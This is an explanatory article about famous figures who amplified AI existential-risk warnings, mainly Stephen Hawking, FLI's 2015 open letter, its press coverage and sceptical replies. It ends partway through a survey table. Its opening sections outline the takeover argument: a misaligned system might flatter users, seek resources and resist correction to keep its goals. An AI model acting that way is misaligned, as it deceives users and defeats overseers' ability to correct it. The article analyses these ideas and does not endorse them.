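# Celebrities and public intellectuals as amplifiers of AI risk warnings

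## What do famous people add to warnings about AI?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists worked on the idea for about fifty years before the general public heard much about it, and the warnings that reached the public came largely from other people. Since 2014 a cosmologist, several billionaires, a podcaster, a historian, film actors and a prince have warned of the danger, most of them with no background in AI research. Famous people like these can be called amplifiers, because they carry specialists' arguments to a much larger audience.

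### The argument and the people who made it

The worry is that AI systems may become far more capable than people at essentially all mental work, a condition researchers call superintelligence, and that such systems may have goals their makers did not intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals would be hard to stop.

The first step in the argument is mostly extrapolation. Computers already outdo people at many tasks, and nobody has found a reason for progress to stop at the human level. When the warnings first made headlines, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarised a survey of the world's top-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person this century, but thought the date was very hard to predict.

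The second step comes from how developers build these systems. They train a system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and the reward only approximates what they want. A chatbot rewarded for high user ratings, for example, may learn to flatter users. Making a system pursue what its makers intend is difficult, and researchers call this the alignment problem. The last step rests on the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more money and computing power, and keeps its goal unchanged. A system would therefore not need malice, or feelings of any kind, to work against people trying to correct it.

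Sceptics dispute each point. Some doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Others expect engineers to find and fix a machine's bad goals long before they matter, as they do with faults in aircraft. Still others point out that a clever program can control only what people connect it to.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, gave an early version of the warning in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is a mental task, a machine better than any person at mental tasks would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He added that people would have to be able to keep the first such machine under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, worked on this control problem from the early 2000s and described it in a chapter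 of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote a book on it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

Famous people entered the discussion with Bostrom's book. *Apocalypse A.I*, by the science writer Michael Shermer, quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommending the book on Twitter, alongside the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Shermer then turns to Yudkowsky's chapter for an account of how the catastrophe might happen. Typically, the well-known names supply the alarm and a reason to read on, while someone most readers have never heard of explains how the catastrophe could come about.

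In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies a rule from ordinary safety practice to AI risk. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a listener assigns each of the three steps a 30 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The combined chance is still nearly 3 per cent, and no airline would fly at such odds. The rule doesn't help anyone estimate the probabilities, and three guesses multiplied together are still a guess. But it does mean that anyone who dismisses the risk has to show much more than that it is unlikely.

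### Who is speaking

Two people can make the same argument in the same words and still give a listener different reasons to believe it. Anyone with enough time can check an argument, whoever makes it. But listeners accept testimony on the speaker's word, so it matters a great deal who is speaking.

Among the famous people who warn about AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are closest to the subject. Both are computer scientists, famous for work on neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. Hinton has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues took that estimate as the starting point for asking five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and the five split three to two. Other insiders reject the premise, including Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield. The Science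 Media Centre's 2023 *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* quotes him as seeing no existential threat "or any evidence for one".

Larger samples do not settle the matter, partly because the answer depends on the question asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked 3,718 researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3 per cent named existential risk, more named the control or alignment of future systems, and a much larger group named the ways people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. Researchers can think a catastrophe is possible without it being their main worry, so the 3 per cent does not show how many believe in the risk. It is also unclear how far skill in AI amounts to expertise on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that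 many highly skilled machine-learning specialists had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe).

The line between expert and celebrity is blurred even when a warning labels its signatories. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS labelled some signatories "AI Scientists" and others "Other Notable Figures". The first group included Hinton and Bengio, but also Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The second included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gates and a US congressman, Ted Lieu. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then referred to the signatories as "these scientists and experts". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025)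 argues that his response glossed over deep divisions among AI researchers, and that policy leaders have often deferred in the same way to an "expert community" in which computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank staff overlap.

Something similar happened a year later, when the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) announced a consensus paper in the journal *Science* by twenty-five of "the world's leading AI scientists". The university named the late Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on human judgement, as one of the co-authors. He was not an AI scientist, though his inclusion made sense because the paper was about governance as well as machines.

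Amplifiers differ in what they add to the warnings. Some are scientists from other fields, such as Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and the astronomer Martin Rees. They can follow a technical argument, and they sell no AI products. They were also in the press before 2014. A University of Nottingham study of British newspaper coverage found that Rees and the Cambridge research centre he helped to found dominated the discussion from 2012. Not all of these scientists predict human extinction. In 2023, Rees called AI a pandemic-scale threat that would not bring about the death of humanity.

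Technologists such as Musk, Altman and Amodei know what the laboratories are building, and they have money at stake in what the public thinks of it. Writers in the humanities, such as the philosopher and podcaster Sam Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, lack the inside knowledge and the company shares, but they offer arguments in plain language that readers can in principle check. Entertainers and political partisans seldom claim any expertise in AI. In 2025, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed the same FLI statement against building superintelligence. Nobody supposed that either had new information about AI, but their signatures were evidence of how widely the worry had spread.

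Famous people also amplify reassurance about AI. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, and a detailed critique of the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, a book by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Kelly and Pinker reach far more readers than most AI researchers who share their view, and like Hawking, they made their names outside AI research. Any skepticism toward famous people's warnings should apply equally to their dismissals.

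### Why fame passes for expertise

The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues began studying speakers' credibility for the US War Department during the Second World War and continued at Yale. They divided credibility into expertise, whether the speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness, whether the speaker would tell the truth. In one well-known experiment, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. Some read an article on whether an atomic submarine was feasible under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read it under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More readers changed their opinions when they saw Oppenheimer's name. Four weeks later the difference had largely gone, because readers remembered the claim but had lost track of who made it. Psychologists call the effect of knowing who said something, as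 distinct from what was said, a source cue.

Hovland's division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness shows why no famous speaker on AI is easy to believe. Heads of AI companies have expertise, but the public has reason to wonder about their motives. A cosmologist knows less about AI but gives the public less reason for suspicion. Academic AI researchers have expertise, but they too depend on funding that follows excitement about the field. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos interviewed 25 specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and many admitted that they often made slightly exaggerated promises to win funding.

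Readers credit a cosmologist with expertise on AI partly because doing so saves effort. People without the time or background to work through an argument rely on shortcuts, and "a brilliant scientist believes it" is a reasonable one in most of life. The shortcut is more tempting with AI than with most subjects, because the subject is intelligence and the speaker is famous for being intelligent. Galanos adds that public "influencers" speak in simplified, big-picture terms that are easier to follow than a practitioner's account of coding, testing and labelling data, and that governments drawing up national strategies are drawn to grand stories.

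Distance from the technical work may also make people more certain. Galanos borrows the idea of a "certainty trough" from another sociologist, Donald MacKenzie. The people who produce technical knowledge are quite uncertain about it, because they see it go wrong. Those who are committed to the technology but do not produce the knowledge are the most certain, and uncertainty rises again among people estranged from the technology. Harry Collins, who studies scientific expertise, similarly thought in 2018 that the strongest belief in human-like AI came from philosophers, evolutionary biologists and other outsiders. That is now a poor description of who is worried, since Hinton and Bengio have spent their careers producing the technical knowledge. Even in 2018 it was a weak reason to disbelieve the outsiders, because someone absorbed in a system's daily failures can miss where it is heading.

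### Galanos's study of the "prestigious commentators"

An earlier study, Galanos's *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), addresses this borrowed authority most directly. It assembles a chronology of public warnings about AI as an existential threat made by well-known scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. It then follows these statements through the press and looks for traces of them in government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Hawking and Musk are the central figures. Galanos calls such a person an "expanding expert", someone who uses the prestige earned in one domain to become a spokesperson in another. Earlier scholars of expertise had mostly studied the relation between scientists and lay people, whereas Galanos studied experts who move into neighbouring fields.

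Galanos judged the commentators' expertise in their own fields undeniable but their knowledge of AI "questionable", while AI specialists were largely missing from the debate. Galanos recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking, and that researchers examine the networks linking the prestigious speakers to the new institutes for studying future risks.

A chronology can show that a warning came before a policy document, and a citation can show that an official had read it, but neither shows that the document would have been different without Hawking. The claim that experts were absent is also too strong. It may be fairer to say that specialists were involved but newspapers quoted someone else. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known names in AI, wrote with Hawking in 2014, and the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial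 superintelligence* (2019) includes an FLI open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, backed by many recognised AI experts.

In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos criticized Hawking and Musk for having "little to no AI programming knowledge". Programming experience helps a good deal in judging how soon a capable system might arrive. It helps much less in judging whether a capable system with a badly chosen goal would resist correction, the question that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom cared about most.

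The recommendation about networks has held up better. According to Galanos's thesis, Bostrom founded one institute devoted to such risks and had a formal role in three others, including FLI, and Hawking gave a warning about AI at the opening of one of the four. Musk's tweet shows that he had read Bostrom. The eminent people giving the same warning in 2014 were to a considerable extent passing on ideas from the same book, though a listener could easily have taken them for independent witnesses.

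People also keep mentioning famous figures years after their warnings. The chair of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened a hearing on AI by invoking the late Stephen Hawking. One witness, the AI ethics specialist Kay Firth-Butterfield, recalled that in 2014 "probably only Stephen Hawking and a few of us" were thinking about such issues. Good's essay was already 49 years old by then.

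The people warning about AI have changed since 2023, and Galanos's lecture discusses this shift using Hinton as its example. Hinton helped build the technology, so the complaint that commentators on existential risk lack programming knowledge doesn't apply to him. Galanos instead examines the rivalry between schools of AI research, and what Hinton's return to the label "artificial intelligence" did for his own school, neural networks, which had long distanced itself from the term.

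## How did Stephen Hawking bring AI risk to a mass audience?

Unlike Hinton, Stephen Hawking had no part in building AI, but he brought the same worry to a mass audience nine years before Hinton did. He was a Cambridge cosmologist known to the public for his books about the universe and for the synthetic voice he used after motor neurone disease left him unable to speak. Between the spring of 2014 and his death in March 2018, he repeatedly discussed AI in print, on television, on Reddit and at conferences. He usually described two possible outcomes, one very good and one very bad, but the public mostly heard about the bad one, through a single sentence from a BBC interview.

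### An article with four authors

Hawking's first warning appeared on 1 May 2014 in a short article in the London newspaper The Independent. He wrote it with Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, but the headline named only Hawking. The article introduced AI risk through *Transcendence*, a newly released film with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman about a superhuman machine mind.

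Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, called dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than the human brain does. They cited I. J. Good's point that machines could improve their own design, a runaway process that the writer Vernor Vinge had called a "singularity". Such machines, they warned, might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

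The four did not put a probability on disaster, and they listed the end of war, disease and poverty among the possible benefits. They complained that the world was neglecting the risks. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly just promise to leave the lights on, yet Hawking and his colleagues thought the world was treating AI more or less that way. They wrote that little serious research was being done outside nonprofit institutes, and named four: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

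The biographical notes under the article listed the authors' university posts, books and prizes, but not their ties to these institutes. A University of Cambridge notice (2014) described Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark was a founder of FLI, which had not yet held its launch event. All four institutes were charities or university centres, so nobody stood to make a fortune, but the article was partly an appeal for its authors' own projects.

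Hawking's 2014 op-ed in *The Independent* came out a few months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and repeated ideas that Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and others had been discussing for years.

### The Future of Life Institute as recruiter

Tegmark founded FLI in March 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three other researchers, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Tallinn had also helped found CSER. Volunteers ran the new institute, which was best at bringing specialists and famous people together.

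Its launch at MIT on 24 May 2014 followed that pattern. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists a panel of the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the economy writer Andrew McAfee, Wilczek, who spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn, who spoke about the long term. The moderator was Alan Alda, the actor best known for the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. The Future of Humanity Institute named Alda among FLI's board members that month, and Wikipedia lists both him and Morgan Freeman on the fourteen-person Scientific Advisory Board. Russell, Church, Wilczek and Musk also sat on it, as did Hawking until he died. When Freeman joined, he had already acted in the film that gave Hawking and his co-authors their opening line.

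Neither actor could judge whether a machine might escape control, and FLI did not need them to. Alda had presented science programmes for years and could keep an audience interested through a panel on gene synthesis. Russell could tell whether the technical claims were sound. Hawking was a scientist whose name alone could make headlines, so he had some of both advantages and was more useful to FLI than anyone else on the board.

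### One sentence on the BBC

On 2 December 2014 Hawking showed journalists a new system that Intel had designed to help him write and speak. Part of it came from SwiftKey, a British company whose software learned how he thought and suggested the word he might want next. The BBC asked him about the upgrade, which used a basic form of AI, and he replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

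BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted his warning on its own near the top and put his praise for existing AI several paragraphs below. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) has the fuller wording. Hawking first said that the primitive forms of AI already in existence had proved "very useful", then began his warning with "But I think", which the BBC left out. Journalists did not misquote him, and most versions kept the word "could".

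His reason was that full AI would "take off on its own", redesigning itself faster and faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". This is Good's argument without the part about control. He explained how machines might overtake people but not why they would then harm them. His language of evolution and competition also suggests a rival species, which leaves him open to the objection that machines have not evolved and have no reason to compete.

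On the same occasion, Hawking told the Financial Times, in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, citing Moore's law, whereas improving people through genetic engineering would take about 18 years to show any benefit. The comparison is poor, because a faster chip does not by itself make a machine more intelligent, and people have become far more capable through writing, schooling and tools with hardly any change in their genes. He also grouped AI with nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses as a threat, and urged people to settle other planets because he thought some disaster on Earth was nearly certain over the next 1,000 or 10,000 years.

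For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and was betting that AI would be a force for good. He said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them infinitely, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them.

### What the January 2015 letter asked for

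A month later, on 2–5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI builders from universities and industry and experts in economics, law and ethics (Future of Life Institute, *Our history*). An open letter followed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including all three founders of DeepMind, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz, Russell and the president of the main professional society for AI research. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed. FLI's page now shows 11,251 signatures.

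The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was mild in tone. The signatories called the potential benefits huge and the dangers "potential pitfalls". They asked for more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wanted economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer security specialists to take part as well as AI researchers, and said useful work could begin at once. They did not call for a ban or a pause. An attached document gave examples of such research, including legal and ethical questions about autonomous weapons, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted. Within days Musk had promised $10 million for grants.

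The line "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence" appears in both the Independent article, which Tegmark co-wrote, and the letter from his institute. Hawking used a close variant in a speech the following year. A reader who saw all three could easily have mistaken them for independent sources.

Bill Gates also expressed concern in the same weeks, during a question session on Reddit. He expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, which he said should be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he thought, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". Gates gave a rough order of events but no reason to think that intelligent machines would be hard to control. Journalists still made plenty of use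 of his comments. Naked Security's *Artificial Intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* quoted Musk and Gates and then, for readers still unpersuaded, cited Hawking as "the man they call The Greatest Living Physicist".

### Competence, not malice

Hawking's best account of the argument also came on Reddit. The moderators collected questions on 27 July 2015, and Hawking, who wrote slowly, chose the ones he could answer and replied on 8 October (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023, in *Science AMA Series*). This format suited him far better than a live interview because he had ten weeks to think.

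*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted Hawking's answers about AI on FLI's site. The first question came from someone who taught AI and was tired of what they called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher wrote that software has no motives or evil morality, but ruthlessly optimises a function that people designed, and is dangerous in cases its designers did not foresee. Hawking agreed, and said that the media often misrepresented such views. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, referring to a very capable system whose goals did not match people's. He compared people to ants, since someone in charge of a hydroelectric project could flood an anthill without hating ants.

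A biologist then asked why an AI would want to take over anything, since living things compete because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce. Hawking accepted the point about evolution and said that a designed machine could in principle have any goal. But he added that survival and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, a point he credited to the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Hawking had left this argument out of his BBC remarks, and it does not depend on the comparison with evolution that he made there.

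Hawking also wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, so readers should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not come in their lifetime. Because safety research might take decades, he wanted it to start well before "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". When asked about unemployment, he worried about who would own the machines. Everyone could live a life of leisure if the wealth were shared, but he thought the trend so far was toward inequality.

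In these answers, Hawking complained about misrepresentation, and the answers were then misrepresented too. The Independent ran *Stephen Hawking* with the headline claim that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", although the article included the line about competence and malice.

### Cambridge, Lisbon and the last book

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he began by joking that history is mostly the history of stupidity, so it was a welcome change to study the future of intelligence. He called powerful AI "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and said nobody yet knew which. He recalled that he and a few others had asked for more research in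 2014, and said, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"

Between listing his short-term worries, autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and reaching that conclusion, Hawking used a new phrase, saying that AI might develop "a will of its own — a will that is in conflict with ours". The idea is close to the mismatch of goals he had described on Reddit, but the wording is worse because "will" suggests a machine that wakes up and rebels, a picture he and the AI teacher had both rejected.

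He gave much the same speech by video to about 15,000 people at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon on 6 November 2017. He said that success in creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know." Ingham's *Stephen Hawking*, published in the month Hawking died, reproduces most of the speech, much of which reuses older material. The passage on interdisciplinary research closely follows the 2015 letter. The gravest line, that people might be "infinitely helped by AI, or ignored by it and sidelined or conceivably destroyed", is Rollo Carpenter's, from the BBC report of 2014, which had quoted him as the less gloomy voice. The same words made headlines as a warning when Hawking said them, which shows how much the speaker can change the way a sentence is received. The Week's *Stephen Hawking* announced that AI could destroy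 humanity.

Hawking also told the Lisbon audience "I am an optimist" and said that AI could work in harmony with people if they prepared for its dangers. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization* noted that he was describing possibilities, "not certainties", although its headline mentioned only the danger. Hawking was not always so balanced. Detrick (2017) notes in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* that only a week earlier he had told *Wired* he thought AI would eventually replace humans altogether.

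Hawking's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, unfinished when he died, appeared seven months later, in October 2018, and collects his earlier statements. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) highlighted the phrase "will of its own", and The Washington Times (2018) quoted it together with the one about competence. Knowles's *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Killer Cyborgs From Beyond The Grave* quotes a passage from the book in which Hawking fears "the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans". Oddly, those are almost exactly the words that the BBC's reporter had used to paraphrase him in 2014. The reporter may have followed Hawking's text closely, or whoever completed the book may have worked from press reports.

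In 2022 Hachette reissued Hawking's answers on AI and on intelligent life beyond Earth as a small book. His sentence to the BBC outlasted all of this. LADbible's *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died* used it years later, although Hawking lived for more than three years after saying it and explained himself much better in that time.

### A physicist as a witness

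Hawking had an advantage over most of the people who now warn about AI, because he owned no AI company and needed no more fame. He did have small ties to the field. Feedzai, which sells AI for detecting fraud, invited him to Lisbon, according to Made in Shoreditch's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night*, and he advised two of the institutes whose work he had praised in 2014. A reply in The Conversation criticized his Cambridge speech, arguing that talk of an existential threat brings researchers generous funding and the company of the technology elite. This is a fair point about research centres in general, and Hawking was opening one that had just received £10 million. But it doesn't explain his own views well, since he could have had money and company from any field he chose.

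Hawking's lack of expertise in AI is the more serious difficulty. Michael Brooks, a British science writer who reviewed Hawking's last book, found its observations on AI "curiously prosaic", and Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) used the review to ask whether fame can stand in for deep knowledge. (The Discovery Institute, which publishes Mind Matters, is best known for promoting intelligent design.) Fame can't, but some steps of Hawking's argument required less knowledge of AI than others. He was well placed to say that physics does not limit intelligence to the level of the human brain. He declined to forecast timing, and he acknowledged relying on Omohundro for his claims about AI's goals. His argument was weakest where he improvised, on Moore's law and biological evolution.

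Hawking's warnings are therefore best treated mostly as a report of what specialists had told him. His agreement shows that a very able outsider found their case convincing, which is some evidence for it. Russell's agreement is stronger evidence because he had spent his career in AI and could judge the technical claims himself. Russell was listed second in the byline of the 2014 article, and most people who heard about Hawking's fears never heard his name.

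## How did AI researchers and journalists respond to the first famous warnings?

FLI released its open letter in January 2015, about a month after Hawking's BBC interview, and the interview influenced much of the reporting. The signatories had asked for more research, but several news outlets reported that they were trying to save humanity from machines. Some AI researchers blamed the press for this, while others blamed Hawking and Musk. Both complaints had some basis, but surveys from the time suggest that the field was more divided than the critics implied.

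### From open letter to "terminators"

The letter used mild language. Its title began *Research Priorities*, and its darkest phrase was "potential pitfalls". Statt (2015), writing for the technology site CNET, began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". He put that machine decades away, but wrote that experts were already preparing for the time "when -- not if" machines became smarter than people. The letter didn't mention such a computer or predict that machines would become smarter than people.

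BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, which was nearly the opposite of the truth. The letter's signatories had recommended "expanded research" and had not promised to restrain anyone. The article itself was better, with sensible passages on job losses and on limiting the damage if an AI system running infrastructure broke down. But it used Hawking's December interview to explain the danger and included a clip of him, so a reader could easily have concluded that the letter itself warned of the end of the human race.

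Other outlets borrowed their imagery from films. IFLScience claimed in a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted to prevent "the creation of terminators". The Register joked about enslavement in *Hawking and friends* (2015), under the label "Rise of the Machines", though its reporter noted that the letter was "considerably more upbeat" than anything Hawking or Musk had been saying. AFP used no such imagery in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), which listed weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for self-driving cars and the prospect of losing control of AI systems. As this list shows, the other journalists had not invented the theme of lost control, but they had made one item among several the whole story.

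Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) blamed lazy reporting. Its writer pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and that both had relied on old remarks by Musk and Hawking, whom the article called "the collective voice of AI panic". FLI made reporting harder by keeping reporters away from the Puerto Rico conference behind the letter and refusing to release a full list of attendees. Still, the writer had no trouble reaching two of the people involved.

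Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said it was partly meant to calm the hysteria. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that researchers worried more about systems that pursue a broad goal in a way nobody anticipated. A mortgage company's software might, for example, break privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna was alarmed that the press had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. She had hoped to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

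The critique was right about the headlines but went too far in accusing journalists of lying. It also played down FLI's interest in superintelligence. Its writer admitted this in an update, after Musk promised FLI $10 million and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. FLI did not disown the coverage, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), on FLI's site, listed CNET and the BBC as sample reports.

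People remembered the letter as more frightening than it was. A year later, The Independent's article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* counted the letter's signatories among those who had warned of an AI apocalypse. Gizmodo Australia made the same mistake while defending them, and included Bill Gates, who does not appear among the prominent signatories on FLI's page.

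A second letter probably added to the confusion. On 28 July 2015 AI researchers issued a call about autonomous weapons, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced. They worried about machines such as armed quadcopters that could pick out and kill people without a human deciding, and thought these feasible "within years, not decades". The campaigners themselves called such weapons "killer robots", and The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015) used the phrase to announce the appeal. By the end of 2015 "killer robots" could mean either a drone that kills on its owner's orders or a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control, although the two raise very different problems.

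### Ng, Brooks and Etzioni

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply to Hawking and Musk. In a February 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, he likened efforts to keep AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said both might be real problems in hundreds of years, but he could not see how to work on them productively now. He saw no path from the software companies were building to evil or sentient AI. Translation programs had been trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

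The danger doesn't depend on sentience, as Hawking's anthill comparison shows. Ng had a stronger argument about timing. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, had written on the World Economic Forum site that the safety research would probably take several decades, so he wanted it to begin long before anyone built such a machine. Ng doubted that anyone could do useful research on a machine so unlike existing ones. Their disagreement was reasonable, but it depended on how far off the machine was, and Ng had little evidence for "hundreds of years". Translation software was indeed weak in 2015, but its weakness was a poor guide to the next decade.

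Ng kept using the line, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), but he always paired it with a warning about unemployment. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs. As a company scientist, he had an obvious interest in people feeling relaxed about AI, but he would hardly have told them that his products would put them out of work if he had only wanted to reassure them.

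Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, had objected in a November 2014 blog post, before Hawking spoke to the BBC. He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. He thought people mistook fast progress on narrow tasks, such as recognising images, for progress towards a machine with its own intentions. His argument was a useful caution about headlines, but it did not show that the narrow methods would stay narrow.

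Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate. A chess program, for example, plays superbly but pursues no other goal. He was right that intelligence does not automatically bring autonomy, but developers can add autonomy deliberately and have good commercial reasons to do so. Etzioni had nonetheless signed FLI's January letter, as had Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Headlines badly misrepresented the letter, which even scientists who thought superintelligence a distraction could sign comfortably.

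### An award and a quarrel

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gives a "Luddite Award" named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2016) gave its award for 2015 to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, naming Musk and Hawking. The alarmists came first in a public vote with 27 per cent, ahead of nine other nominees that included states that banned red light cameras. The campaign against autonomous weapons was a separate nominee.

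Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, conceded that neither man was personally a Luddite and that Musk was paying for AI safety research. But he complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten politicians and the public, who might then support less research. This was a prediction, and he named no funder who had pulled back. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the computing society ACM's Ubiquity blog, called the prize "dumb" and objected that not all innovation is good.

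In July 2017 Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly about the dangers of AI. Musk had just urged US state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Asked about Musk's fears during a live Facebook broadcast, Zuckerberg said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", because AI would diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, and slowing it down would lead to more deaths. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

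Zuckerberg had an argument, since delay does have drawbacks, but it did not settle whether people could control a far more capable system. Musk offered only a remark about expertise, which was awkward because AI researchers had been questioning his own expertise for three years. Both men ran companies that were investing heavily in AI. The exchange is a good example of testimony crowding out argument, because readers learned little except that two famous men disagreed.

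### What the experts told the pollsters

The Popular Science writer claimed that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". The best evidence from those years is a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent out in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. They sent it to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

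| Group | Replies | Year with an even chance of human-level AI (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
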